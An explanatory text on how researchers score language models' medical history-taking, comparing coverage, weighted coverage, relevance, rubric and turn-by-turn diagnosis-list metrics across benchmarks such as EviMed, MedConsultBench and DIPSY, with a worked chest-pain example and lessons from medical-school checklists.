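Researchers can score a model's questions separately from its diagnosis, just as the last test of DiagAgent scored its choice of examinations separately. For history-taking, they usually split the case into facts and compare the ones the model's questions bring out with a reference set of facts that a good history should cover. They also count questions, have a judge model award points for the interview, or check at each turn whether the diagnoses the model is considering fit the answers so far. These methods can rank the same two interviews in opposite orders.

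### Coverage

Let E be the reference set and Ê the set of facts that the model obtained. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, define coverage as

Coverage = |Ê ∩ E| / |E|

This is the number of reference facts that the model obtained, divided by the number in the set.

Suppose the reference set for the man with chest pain consists of his ten hidden facts, and two doctor models question him. One conducts a focused interview, asking what the pain feels like, what makes it better or worse, whether he has had a fever, and whether he has been ill recently. His record has no answer about fever, but the other three questions bring out the four decisive facts, and the model diagnoses acute pericarditis. Its coverage is 4/10, or 0.4.

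The other model interviews more broadly, asking about breathlessness and leg swelling, heart disease in the family, smoking, medicines and work. These five questions bring out the remaining six facts, and the model diagnoses a heart attack. Because every fact counts equally, its coverage is 0.6, and it scores higher despite the wrong diagnosis.

### Weighting the facts

One remedy is to give each fact u a weight w(u):

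Weighted coverage = (sum of w(u) over the reference facts obtained) / (sum of w(u) over all reference facts)

If each decisive fact has a weight of 3 and each other fact a weight of 1, the weights add up to 18. The focused interview then scores 12/18, or 0.67, and the broad one 6/18, or 0.33. Any weight above 1.5 for the decisive facts reverses the original order.

The result depends on what the weights stand for. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of 3 for warning signs such as low blood pressure, 2 for facts that define the condition, including key risk factors, and 1 for supporting details. On that scale, breathlessness and leg swelling could each count 3, because they bear on a possible clot in the lung. The smoking and the father's heart attack would count 2 each, and the medicines and the job 1 each, so the broad interview would total 12. The four decisive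 facts would count 2 each and total 8. The broad interview would again score 0.6 and the other 0.4, because these weights reflect danger as well as diagnostic value. Expected information gain would measure diagnostic value more purely, but it changes with every answer, so it can't supply a fixed list of weights.

Another remedy is to shorten the list. Qiao and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan drew up a minimum set of at most 12 facts for each diagnosis. They drew on patterns in past consultations and on medical guidelines, and clinicians pruned the result. If the minimum set for pericarditis were the four decisive facts, the focused interview would cover all of it and the broad one none. But a model would then get no credit for checking whether the man was breathless.

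MedConsultBench then multiplies coverage of the minimum set by a bonus for speed:

Completeness = coverage of the minimum set × (turn limit / turns used)

With a limit of 20 turns, a model that obtains half the set in five turns scores 0.5 × 20/5, or 2, while one that obtains all of it in 20 turns scores 1. The formula therefore favours stopping early, which is questionable for models that tend to diagnose too soon. The paper describes 1.0 as the score for obtaining the full set in the first turn, but the formula gives 20.

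Qiao and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between 0.52 and 0.81, while a baseline from real online consultations scored 1.785. Because the speed bonus is never less than 1, a model's average coverage can't exceed its score. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, therefore obtained at most 81% of the minimum set on average.

Qiao and colleagues measure waste by dividing the total weight of the facts obtained outside the minimum set by the total weight of the set itself. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest ratio among the models, 0.83, so the inessential facts it collected weighed nearly as much as the whole minimum set. The real consultations had a ratio of 0.033, but the comparison probably favoured them because Qiao and colleagues derived their minimum sets and question types largely from 35,792 real consultations of the same kind.

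They also checked whether each question was of a type that doctors typically ask at that point. Gemini 3 Pro's questions matched 55% of the time, and questions from the real consultations matched only 58.5% of the time. Doctors evidently differ a lot in what they ask next, so a question that doesn't match may still be a good one.

MedConsultBench also covers treatment and follow-up questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.76 for diagnosis alone, 0.64 when the scoring included the process, and 0.52 for the whole consultation, including drug safety.

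### Models that ask more and diagnose worse

The mismatch between coverage and diagnosis in the chest pain example also appeared in EviMed, a test of 1,000 cases by Long and colleagues at Fudan University. They took 200 cases from each of five sources: AgentClinic's exam cases, CRAFT-MD's skin cases, difficult cases from leading medical journals, published reports of rare diseases, and hospital records. GPT-5-mini split each case into atomic facts, about 10 for the average skin case and 43 for the average hospital record. To check that the splitting had lost nothing important, the researchers compared the accuracy of diagnoses made from the original cases and from the lists of facts. It differed by at most 2.5 percentage points in any source.

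The simulated patient chooses at most two facts per reply, much as in MEDIQ's Fact-Select design. A separate model reports examination and test results, and answers "normal" if the record doesn't include a result. The doctor model has 16 turns and can use each one to ask one question, order one test or give its diagnosis.

Ten models diagnosed every case twice, once from the complete record and once by asking questions. Their accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on average when they had to ask. GPT-5 fell from 97.5% to 78.0% on the exam-style cases and from 75.0% to 37.0% on the rare diseases. The table gives the results for five of the models on these two sets of cases.

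| Model | Exam-style: full record | Exam-style: coverage | Exam-style: by asking | Rare diseases: full record | Rare diseases: coverage | Rare diseases: by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 31.3% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.0% | 33.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% | 35.7% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.5% | 44.3% | 70.5% | 61.5% | 49.1% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 19.5% | 41.2% | 5.0% |
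| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 47.8% | 57.5% | 23.0% | 45.0% | 9.0% |

On the exam-style cases, GPT-5 made the most correct diagnoses but had the second-lowest coverage of the ten models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest coverage, but its diagnostic accuracy was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5's. Within the Qwen2.5 family, size made little difference to coverage. On the rare diseases, Qwen2.5-72B covered 41.6% of the facts and Qwen2.5-7B covered 41.2%, although the larger model correctly diagnosed 32.0% of the cases from the full record and the smaller one 19.5%.

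GPT-5's low coverage is not necessarily a fault. Long and colleagues describe the reference set as the evidence relevant to the diagnosis, but GPT-5-mini made it by splitting up the whole case, so it probably contains many facts that the diagnosis doesn't need. The instructions also told the doctor models to gather enough information in as few turns as possible, so a model that follows them well will have low coverage. GPT-5 used an average of 7.4 of its 16 turns on the exam-style cases. But it missed about a fifth of these cases when it had to gather the information itself, although it could diagnose nearly all the exam-style cases from the full record. In many of the missed cases, it probably stopped without something it needed.

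Coverage and accuracy generally rose together, and in the two hardest sources the successful interviews had higher coverage than the failed ones. This doesn't show that collecting more facts would have prevented the failures, since a straightforward case may make both questioning and diagnosis easier. Long and colleagues also varied the turn limit for Qwen2.5-72B on the journal cases. Both scores rose steeply over the first few turns, and accuracy levelled off slightly before coverage did, so the last facts the model collected seldom changed its diagnosis.

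#### Dividing the work between two models

If asking and reasoning are partly separate skills, a model that asks well could be paired with one that reasons well. Long and colleagues tested this within a method they call REFINE. One model questions the patient, and others summarise the answers, propose a diagnosis and check whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence falls short, the checker lists what is missing and the questioning resumes. The table shows averages over the five sources.

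| Model that asks | Model that summarises, diagnoses and checks | Coverage | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 63.9% | 58.2% |

When the small model asked the questions for the stronger one, the pair scored 58.2%, compared with 51.5% for the stronger model alone. Nearly all the gain came from the exam-style cases, journal cases and rare diseases.

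Qwen2.5-7B's coverage depended partly on a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, checking for gaps. Qwen2.5-7B covered 46.0% of the facts when it judged for itself whether the evidence was sufficient, and 63.9% when GPT-5-mini judged this and listed what was missing. When GPT-5-mini checked both models, Qwen2.5-7B still collected more facts than GPT-5-mini did. GPT-5-mini may have drawn conclusions early and inferred some answers instead of asking for them, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

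REFINE itself helped more than pairing GPT-5-mini with Qwen2.5-7B. It raised GPT-5-mini's average from 40.7% in the ordinary interviews to 51.5%, a gain of 10.8 points, and letting Qwen2.5-7B ask the questions added another 6.7 points. GPT-5-mini diagnosed 74.9% of the cases from the full records, so the pair closed about half of the gap between ordinary interviews and full records. With Qwen2.5-7B, REFINE took about 16 times as long per turn as an ordinary interview.

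### Relevance and efficiency

Coverage doesn't fall when a model asks useless questions, so researchers often pair it with a score that does:

Relevance = questions that obtain a reference fact / all questions asked

In the chest pain example, the focused interview scores 3/4 and the broad interview 5/5. The focused interview loses a quarter of its score only because the record has no answer to its sensible question about fever.

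Efficiency is usually measured by the number of questions asked or the number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Long and colleagues also divide coverage by the number of turns. Any such ratio favours a short interview. A model that asked the man only what makes the pain better or worse would get two facts from one question, twice the rate of the focused interview, but would miss the cold.

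| Score | Focused interview | Broad interview |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Coverage per question | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Coverage with decisive facts weighted 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Diagnosis | Acute pericarditis (correct) | Heart attack (wrong) |

The focused interview does better only on the number of questions, the weighted coverage and the diagnosis.

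*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines coverage, relevance and efficiency in a test called MAQuE, which has 2,824 cases from 21 medical specialties. Its ten measures also include the accuracy of the diagnosis, how much accuracy varies between specialties, whether the model stays in its role, whether its questions follow logically, and how clear and empathetic they are. Eleven models interviewed the simulated patients, but GPT-5 made every diagnosis, so differences in accuracy came from the interviews, not from the interviewers' ability to diagnose.

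GPT-5 diagnosed 40.4% of the patients correctly from the opening complaint alone and 85.2% from the full record. With an interview, it diagnosed between 46.4% and 69.2% correctly, depending on the interviewer, and it did best with GPT-4o's interviews. Even those left out information that GPT-5 could have used. This is stronger evidence of incomplete questioning than a low coverage score, because it shows how the missing facts affected diagnosis.

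Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest coverage, 38.5%. The test's rules lowered this figure, since a patient gives at most three facts per turn and the interview ends after ten turns, which allows 30 facts when the average exam case has 36. The simulated patient also affected the score. GPT-4o mini covered 51% of the facts with a plain patient, but 40% after the researchers limited how much the patient revealed, varied its way of speaking, and added vague memories and emotional replies. Coverage figures from different tests are therefore not comparable.

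Relevance scores revealed little about the models Gong and colleagues tested. Ten of the eleven scored between 0.83 and 0.95. DeepSeek-V3 was near the top with 0.94, and almost all of its questions were on topic, but it asked too few. It stopped after about five questions, covered 23% of the facts and led GPT-5 to the right diagnosis in only 55.5% of cases. It is also unclear how the judge model arrived at the relevance scores, because the paper prints the same instructions for relevance as for coverage.

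The efficiency ranking depends on whether we count questions or tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked 6.7 questions per patient and GPT-4o asked 9.6, so Gemini took less of the patient's time. But Gemini reasoned at length before each question and used about 11,300 tokens per interview, while GPT-4o used about 180.

### Points on a rubric

Counting facts ignores the way a model asks and reasons. A judge model can assess these things by awarding points to a transcript against written criteria, as examiners do in an OSCE. The total is

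Total = Σ (points available for criterion d × share earned on criterion d)

where Σ means the sum over all the criteria. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ClinDEF*, use seven criteria that add up to 100 points. Two of them concern information gathering: exploring the main complaint (10 points) and completeness of the history (10). The others are the logical link between evidence and conclusions (20), reasons for ordering tests (10), the list of alternative diagnoses (10), correctness of the diagnosis (30) and openness about uncertainty (10). Five judge models score each interview on each criterion, and the final score is the average after dropping the highest and the lowest.

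The rubric scores the completeness of the history on six components, which are present illness, past history, medicines, allergies, family history and social history. A model earns 10 points for covering all six in adequate detail, 8 for four or five, 6 for three, and down to 2 for one. The focused interview with the chest pain patient covers only the present illness, if the cold counts as part of it, and earns 2 points. The broad interview covers the present illness, medicines, family history and social history, and could earn 8. It would then lose far more on the diagnosis, where a wrong answer that ignores or contradicts key findings earns at most 9 of the 30 points.

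Among the 15 models tested, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest score for completeness of the history, 3.8 out of 10, but the lowest diagnostic accuracy, 48.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 72.9%, but scored 2.6 for completeness. No model scored above 6.3 for exploring the main complaint. Gemini still had the highest total and Qwen2.5-7B the lowest, because only 20 of the 100 points depend on information gathering. The total therefore adds little information about a model's questioning beyond what its accuracy already shows.

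Tang and colleagues also report a positive hit rate, the share of all findings that are positive, which ranged from 54% to 71%. It resembles relevance, but each denied symptom lowers it. Doctors ask about breathlessness partly to rule it out, so a careful interviewer can have a low hit rate.

### Comparing the model's candidates with the diagnoses still possible

The scores so far judge an interview after it has ended, against a list that stays the same throughout. But a good question at turn 2 may be pointless at turn 8, and a diagnosis that is reasonable after one answer may be unreasonable after five. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) scores each turn based on the information available at that point. Its setting is psychiatry, where diagnosis depends mainly on what patients say.

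DIPSY has 345 simulated patients, covering 23 disorders with five clinical profiles per disorder and three personas per profile. The profiles come from MentalKG, a database that links disorders to the symptoms and other requirements in the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. For each item in a profile, a language model wrote a sentence in the patient's own words that suits the persona's age, job and education and does not name the symptom.

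When the doctor model asks a question, the patient model first identifies the one item in the profile that the question is about. A separate step then writes the reply, and it receives only that item. If no item fits, the patient says that it isn't sure or hasn't noticed anything like that. Because each question releases at most one item, the researchers can trace every fact to the question that brought it out. Liao and colleagues' simulator, described earlier, separates the search from the reply in the same way.

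#### The reference set of diagnoses

After every answer, the doctor model lists its candidate diagnoses. The scoring program builds its own list from the answers so far.

1. It excludes every disorder for which the patient has denied a mandatory symptom.
2. It sorts the rest into three levels. Disorders whose mandatory symptom requirements are all met come highest. Next come those with at least one mandatory symptom confirmed, and then those with only optional symptoms confirmed.
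3. It keeps the disorders in the highest level that has any.
4. It adds the patient's true disorder if that is missing.

The main score compares the two lists using the Jaccard index, the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number on either:

Jaccard = |model's list ∩ reference list| / |model's list ∪ reference list|

Suppose the chest pain patient's answers so far leave pericarditis and acid reflux possible, so these two make up the reference list, and the model lists pericarditis, a heart attack and a clot in the lung. One diagnosis is on both lists and four are on at least one, so the score is 0.25. Shin and colleagues also report precision, the share of the model's list that is on the reference list (here 1/3), and recall, the share of the reference list that the model included (here 1/2). Low precision means the model listed diagnoses the evidence doesn't support, and low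 recall means it ruled out some diagnoses too soon.

These rules don't always produce the list a careful doctor would keep. Once one disorder meets all its requirements, the program drops every disorder that has met only some, even if the doctor hasn't asked about the remaining symptoms yet. The program also adds the true disorder, which the doctor doesn't know, so a model can lose points for leaving that disorder out even when nothing the patient has said suggests it.

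#### The question-targeting score

A separate score judges each question against the model's own list of candidates, so a model with the wrong candidates can still earn credit for a sensible question. A symptom counts as relevant if it belongs to some of the candidates but not all, or if one of them requires it. The score is

Question targeting = share of the question's symptoms that are relevant × (1 − share already confirmed or denied)

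If a model is choosing between pericarditis and a heart attack, asking about posture scores 1, asking about it again scores 0, and asking about posture and work in one question scores 0.5.

The score doesn't measure how much a question helps. If the database listed a family history of heart disease under heart attack but not under pericarditis, asking about the man's father would also score 1, even though that question was worth about a fiftieth as much as the one about posture in the earlier calculation.

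To validate the scores, two psychiatrists rated 397 of the models' lists and 351 of their questions from 46 interviews. The Jaccard score correlated with their ratings of the lists at 0.43, and question targeting correlated with their ratings of the questions at 0.46. Each score had almost no correlation with the ratings for the other (0.07 and 0.06), so the two scores measure different things. However, each accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the psychiatrists' ratings. Even this agreement was probably raised by the rating criteria, which closely matched what the scores reward, for example by marking down repeated questions. The scores are better suited to comparing averages over hundreds of interviews than to judging a single question.

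#### Similar accuracy in 7 turns or 15

Shin and colleagues tested five doctor models with a limit of 20 turns. The table shows the results when GPT 5.6 Terra played the patient and extracted the evidence for scoring. Evidence sufficiency is the share of the requirements for the model's chosen diagnosis that the interview established, even if the diagnosis was wrong.

| Doctor model | Correct diagnoses | Turns | Jaccard | Question targeting | Evidence sufficiency |
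|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 8.4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4 | 73.9% | 15.1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 7.3 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.1% | 11.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.4% | 19.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

The top three models are within five points of one another on accuracy, a gap that could be partly chance with 345 patients. GPT 5.4 took about twice as many turns as Gemini 3.8 Flash and established slightly more of the evidence for its diagnoses. It also listed more of the possible diagnoses, with a recall of 0.65 against 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest precision, 0.72. A clinician who will review the transcript may want the evidence from the extra questions, but a patient at home may give up before turn 15.

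Many of those additional turns added little. In one interview with a patient who had generalized anxiety disorder, GPT 5.4's list matched the reference list from turn 5 onwards, but the model kept asking questions until turn 20. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly diagnosed another patient with the same disorder in seven turns, and every question it asked after the opening one scored 1.

The number of turns also depended on the simulated patient. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as patient and judge, GPT 5.4 averaged 10.6 turns instead of 15.1, and the other models also took fewer turns. The order of the five models by turns, Jaccard score and question targeting stayed the same. Comparisons between models therefore seem more reliable than the absolute figures.

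Among successful interviews, those whose lists had higher Jaccard scores over the first three turns tended to need slightly fewer turns afterwards. An increase of 0.1 in the early score was associated with about a quarter of a turn less.

Scoring evidence separately from accuracy also revealed a failure that neither score would show alone. In 30% of Llama 3.3 70B's interviews and 19% of Qwen3 235B's, the diagnosis was wrong although the interview had established at least half of its requirements. One of Qwen's patients had bipolar II disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with milder periods of unusually high energy. By turn 7, Qwen was considering only major depression. At turn 9, the patient described taking on extra work and messaging people unprompted with ideas, which pointed to one of the high periods. Qwen kept asking about depression and diagnosed it, with an evidence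 sufficiency of 1.00.

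## Where scoring against a reference list goes wrong

Qwen's wrong diagnosis earned full marks for evidence because its interview was scored only against the requirements for depression. A score of this kind can be no better than its reference list. Reference lists distort interview scores in six ways, and medical schools ran into several of them decades ago, when they began to examine students with checklists.

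### The list is one clinician's version of the case

Most reference sets come from a case record, which contains what one clinician asked and thought worth writing down. Another clinician would have left a different record. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, a *BMJ* article, reports that doctors who write checklists often disagree about which items to include and how much each should count.

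Different sets of facts can also justify the same diagnosis. In the earlier calculation, which compared pericarditis only with a heart attack, "yes" answers about leaning forward and a recent cold raised the probability of pericarditis to 0.98. A doctor who stopped there would have two of the man's ten facts, a coverage of 0.2. Another doctor might become nearly as sure after learning that the man's pain is sharp and gets worse when he lies flat. That doctor would also score 0.2, though the two doctors would share no facts.

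A single list puts a model at a disadvantage if it regularly takes a shorter route to the diagnosis, as GPT-5 may have done in EviMed. The best defence of a single list is that every model is scored against the same one. If the case writer left out a good question, all the models that ask it lose credit, and these losses should largely even out over hundreds of cases. This defence works when the models differ mainly in how thorough they are.

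### Routine questions earn as much as decisive ones

Equal weights let a broad interview of the man with chest pain outscore a focused one that led to the right diagnosis. A points system can do the same even when its designers have thought about the weights. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes GPBench, a test in which models questioned 70 simulated patients. General practitioners scored the interviews out of 100, using the same rubric for every patient.

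| Part of the interview | Points |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, occupation and similar details | 5 |
| Onset and possible causes | 6 |
| Character of the main symptom, including what eases or worsens it | 10 |
| Symptoms that help to separate possible diagnoses | 6 |
| Rest of the present illness, including earlier tests and treatment | 28 |
| Past, personal, menstrual, marital and family history | 15 |
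| Interviewing skill and professional manner | 30 |

Under this rubric, symptoms that separate one diagnosis from another are worth one point more than the patient's basic details. The 10 points for character would cover the sharpness of the man's pain and the two effects of posture, along with the pain's location, duration and severity. The cold might earn some of the 6 points for onset and causes.

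Routine questions do have a purpose. A doctor about to prescribe needs to know about medicines and allergies, and a doctor who doesn't yet know the disease can't tell which questions will turn out to be routine. GPBench tests general practice as a whole, so rewarding a rounded history is reasonable. The best model, o1-preview, scored 55.2, lower than the two doctors with under five years' experience who took the same test. This is fair evidence that the models took less complete histories than junior doctors, but much weaker evidence about whether they asked the questions that mattered for the diagnosis.

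### A sensible question can score nothing

The focused interview included a question about fever, which earned no credit because the man's record doesn't mention fever. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of patients with pericarditis and 5% of those with a heart attack have a fever. If the two diseases are equally likely beforehand, a "no" lowers the probability of pericarditis from 0.5 to 0.39. On average, the question provides 0.14 bits of information, compared with 0.01 bits for the question about the man's father, which did count toward coverage.

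In *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a good question lowers the model's score if it is missing from the case's question bank. The paper adapts its 44 cases from practice material for a former part of the American medical licensing exam, in which candidates questioned standardized patients. A judge model gives a question one point if it matches an entry in the bank and doesn't repeat an earlier question. The final score is the share of questions that earn a point.

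A study at the University of Tübingen suggests how often this could happen. In *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking* (Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues, 2024), 106 medical students questioned a patient played by GPT-4 from a detailed script. The researchers checked 410 exchanges. The script had no answer to the student's question in 13 of them and only a partial or indirect answer in 28, so about one question in ten went beyond it. One student asked whether anyone around the patient had been ill, and the patient replied that his wife and both sons were well, none of which was in the script. Cases made from exam questions contain far less detail than this script, so doctor models probably ask questions that go beyond the case more often.

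Test builders can solve part of the problem by listing topics instead of findings. Nogales, Denizon and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation*, told their judge models to tick an item such as headache whether the patient had the symptom or denied it. Ruling out a symptom then earns as much credit as finding one, as long as the topic is on the list.

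When calculating relevance, the scorer can leave out unanswerable questions about topics that are not on the list. The relevance of the focused interview would then rise from 3/4 to 3/3. But pointless questions would no longer lower relevance either, unless a clinician or a judge model decided which questions were sensible.

### The size of a fact is arbitrary

A case writer can divide the same information into more or fewer facts. The table shows the two interviews with the man with chest pain under five such divisions. What each interviewer learned does not change from row to row.

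| How the list divides the facts | Facts in the list | Focused interview | Broad interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original case | 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Lying flat and leaning forward become one fact | 9 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Breathlessness and leg swelling become one fact | 9 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| As in the row above, and smoking and driving become one fact | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As in the row above, and the cold and its date become two facts | 9 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

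None of these divisions is unreasonable, yet the focused interview is far behind in the second row and ahead in the last. EviMed checks that splitting the cases loses nothing important, but this doesn't settle which division to use, because a list could pass the check with half as many facts or twice as many.

How much an item covers also affects whether scorers agree. In the Tübingen study, GPT-4 and a human rater separately marked which topics each student had covered. The script's entry for "current weight" included the patient's height, old weight and new weight. GPT-4 accepted any question about weight and gave credit to 79% of the students, while the human rater required the actual weight and gave credit to 29%. The script also mentioned frequent urination under both "urination" and "kidney", so a single question about urination could earn two points from one scorer and one from the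 other. GPT-4 credited 66% of the students with asking about the kidneys, and the human rater credited 30%.

Holderried and colleagues recommend defining each topic more narrowly and placing each piece of information under only one topic. A workable rule would be to count whatever one focused question normally brings out as one fact, so the answer to "What makes it better or worse?" would be one fact about posture. This makes lists more consistent, but somebody still has to apply the rule to every case, and doctors word their questions differently.

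### Several questions at once

If the broad interviewer had asked all five of its questions in one turn, its coverage would still have been 0.6, but its coverage per turn would have risen from 0.12 to 0.6. A language model playing the patient can answer all five, but a person asked about breathlessness, family, smoking, medicines and work at once would probably answer one or two and forget the rest.

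Students rarely bundle questions. In Tübingen, 62 of their 1,894 questions (3.3%) asked more than one thing. Doctor models have more reason to bundle, because many tests limit the number of turns. GPBench has 13 headings for the patient's information but allows only ten rounds of questions. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) allows 12 turns. It has 5,200 invented patients with about 12 scoring criteria each, and its prompt tells the doctor model which qualities the scoring covers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, met about 52% of the criteria. None of these teams measured how much of a model's score came from bundled questions.

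The simplest protection against several questions being asked in one turn is to limit the patient to two facts per reply, as in MEDIQ and EviMed. The scorer can also split each turn into separate questions before counting them. Both methods penalise some good practice, since a doctor might naturally ask about breathlessness and leg swelling together.

Neither method deals with a model that asks every patient the same long series of questions, one at a time. The relevance score doesn't detect this because standard questions usually match something on the list, as all five of the broad interviewer's questions did.

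### Facts the patient volunteers

A patient may mention a fact that the doctor didn't ask about. That fact should count when the scorer is deciding whether the doctor had enough information to justify a diagnosis, but a score for questioning should include only the facts that the doctor's questions brought out.

The Tübingen instructions asked GPT-4 to make a single judgment of whether a piece of information had appeared in the chat or the student had asked about it. In one conversation, the patient mentioned frequent minor infections along with thirst and dizziness. GPT-4 ticked "infections" and the human rater did not. Overall, though, GPT-4 credited fewer students with this topic than the human rater did (21% versus 35%). The researchers blamed the disagreement on a loosely defined category that mixed recent infections with infectious diseases. Counting information that merely appears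 in the chat is a bigger problem when simulated patients overshare, because oversharing raises the coverage of every doctor model, including those that ask poor questions.

The best solution is to trace each fact to the question that prompted it, as DIPSY does, and to report the facts a model received separately from those it asked for. Applied strictly, this rule would unfairly deny credit for facts drawn out by open questions. If a doctor says "Tell me about the pain" and the man describes its sharpness and the effect of lying flat, the doctor has questioned him well, although the question named neither. Scorers could credit facts that fall within the question's topic, but they would then have to decide how broad a topic may be.

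### What medical schools learned about checklists

Medical examiners first met these problems in paper exams. American examining boards once widely used patient management problems, in which the candidate read an opening scene, chose questions, examinations and treatments from printed lists, and saw the result of each choice. Examiners typically added points for useful choices and subtracted points for harmful ones. A candidate who chose nearly every reasonable option could score very well, while an experienced doctor who went straight to the diagnosis missed points.

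Changing the scoring did not help much. Researchers used nine methods to score 4,590 first-time candidates on 16 of these problems from a certifying exam. The methods included scores for efficiency, data gathering alone and agreement with experts. All nine correlated highly with one another and with the candidates' multiple-choice scores, but only moderately with independent measures of competence, such as ratings from the directors of the candidates' training programmes. In *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*, Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985) found that the two formats measured largely the same thing and that multiple-choice questions were more reliable for the testing time they took.

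That conclusion doesn't carry over to interactive tests of language models. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, some models that outperformed others on full records did worse than them when they had to ask for the information, so the two formats measured different things. The contrast may arise because candidates chose questions from printed lists, whereas doctor models have to think of their own.

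Checklists for live interviews had a related fault. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each person interviewed two standardized patients for 15 minutes. An examiner completed a yes-or-no checklist of content and gave a global rating, an overall judgement of how well the person conducted the interview. The practising physicians had the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

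*The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002) looked for what the physicians did differently. The researchers coded everything the interviewers said in videotaped interviews by groups of the same kind and size. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the physicians said. Much of the rest was summaries, explanations and expressions of empathy, which a list of expected questions does not reward. The groups differed significantly only in how they used summaries, and the researchers concluded that the signs of expertise were too subtle to capture by counting.

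Experts' global ratings are one alternative to a checklist. In a study of operative skill, Regehr and colleagues reported in 1998 that these ratings were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores and had better validity, and that adding the checklist did not improve them. The finding is less direct evidence about interviews, because an expert assessing an operation can watch the work and inspect the result. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, also raises the possibility that general-purpose rating scales describe expertise too narrowly.

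Later results are less damaging to checklists. In one set of exams, internal medicine residents in their first four years went through 27 stations. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one. These residents may still be learning to be thorough, so a checklist can track their progress even if it penalises more experienced doctors who have learned what to leave out. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* found that checklist scores were correlated with examiners' ratings of broader skills, and concluded that no one method was best.

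Like Hodges's physicians, GPT-5 in EviMed covered little of the reference list and diagnosed well, but some of the facts it skipped probably mattered. Low coverage may come from expertise or carelessness, and the coverage score can't distinguish the two.

Global ratings would be harder to adopt for testing models than they were for testing students. The ratings worked because experienced clinicians gave them. Tests with thousands of interviews rely on judge models instead, and the evidence so far suggests that judge models agree with clinicians least on overall judgements.

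### How well the scorers agree

Two scorers who both tick most items will often agree by luck. Studies of agreement therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If one scorer ticks 67% of the items and another ticks 65%, by chance they would both tick 0.67 × 0.65 of the items and both leave out 0.33 × 0.35, for a total agreement of 55%. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or 0.89.

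Those figures are close to the ones in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026). Third-year medical students had interviewed actors who portrayed a patient with chest pain, and Nolan and Burke carefully transcribed 12 of the 52 recordings. A physician, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro then each marked which of 55 history items the student had obtained. Kappa was 0.89 between the physician and each model, and 0.84 between the two models. The physician therefore disagreed with each model on roughly three items per interview.

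Agreement was lower on 19 items about the student's assessment, treatment plan and advice to the patient, where kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.72. This is the best evidence that judge models are better at checking whether something came up than at judging reasoning. But the study covered only one case at one medical school, with one human scorer. The actors also made an average of one factual error per interview, which the researchers removed before scoring, so the transcripts were cleaner than an ordinary conversation.

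The table compares this study with others that measured agreement.

| Study | What they scored | Scorers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan and Burke | 12 student interviews, history items | Two models and a physician | κ 0.84 to 0.89 |
| Nolan and Burke | The same interviews, reasoning and plan | Two models and a physician | κ 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Holderried and colleagues | 106 student interviews | GPT-4 and a human rater | κ 0.83 |
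| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4's questions | Three experts with one another | Correlation 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4's questions | GPT-4 with the experts' average | Correlation 0.90 |
| Nogales and colleagues | 79 records written by students | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and professors | Same mark on 85% of items |
| MedDialogRubrics | Interviews by three models | Majority of three judge models with experts | F1 of 75% to 79% |

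F1 combines how many of a judge's ticks were right with how many of the correct ticks it found.

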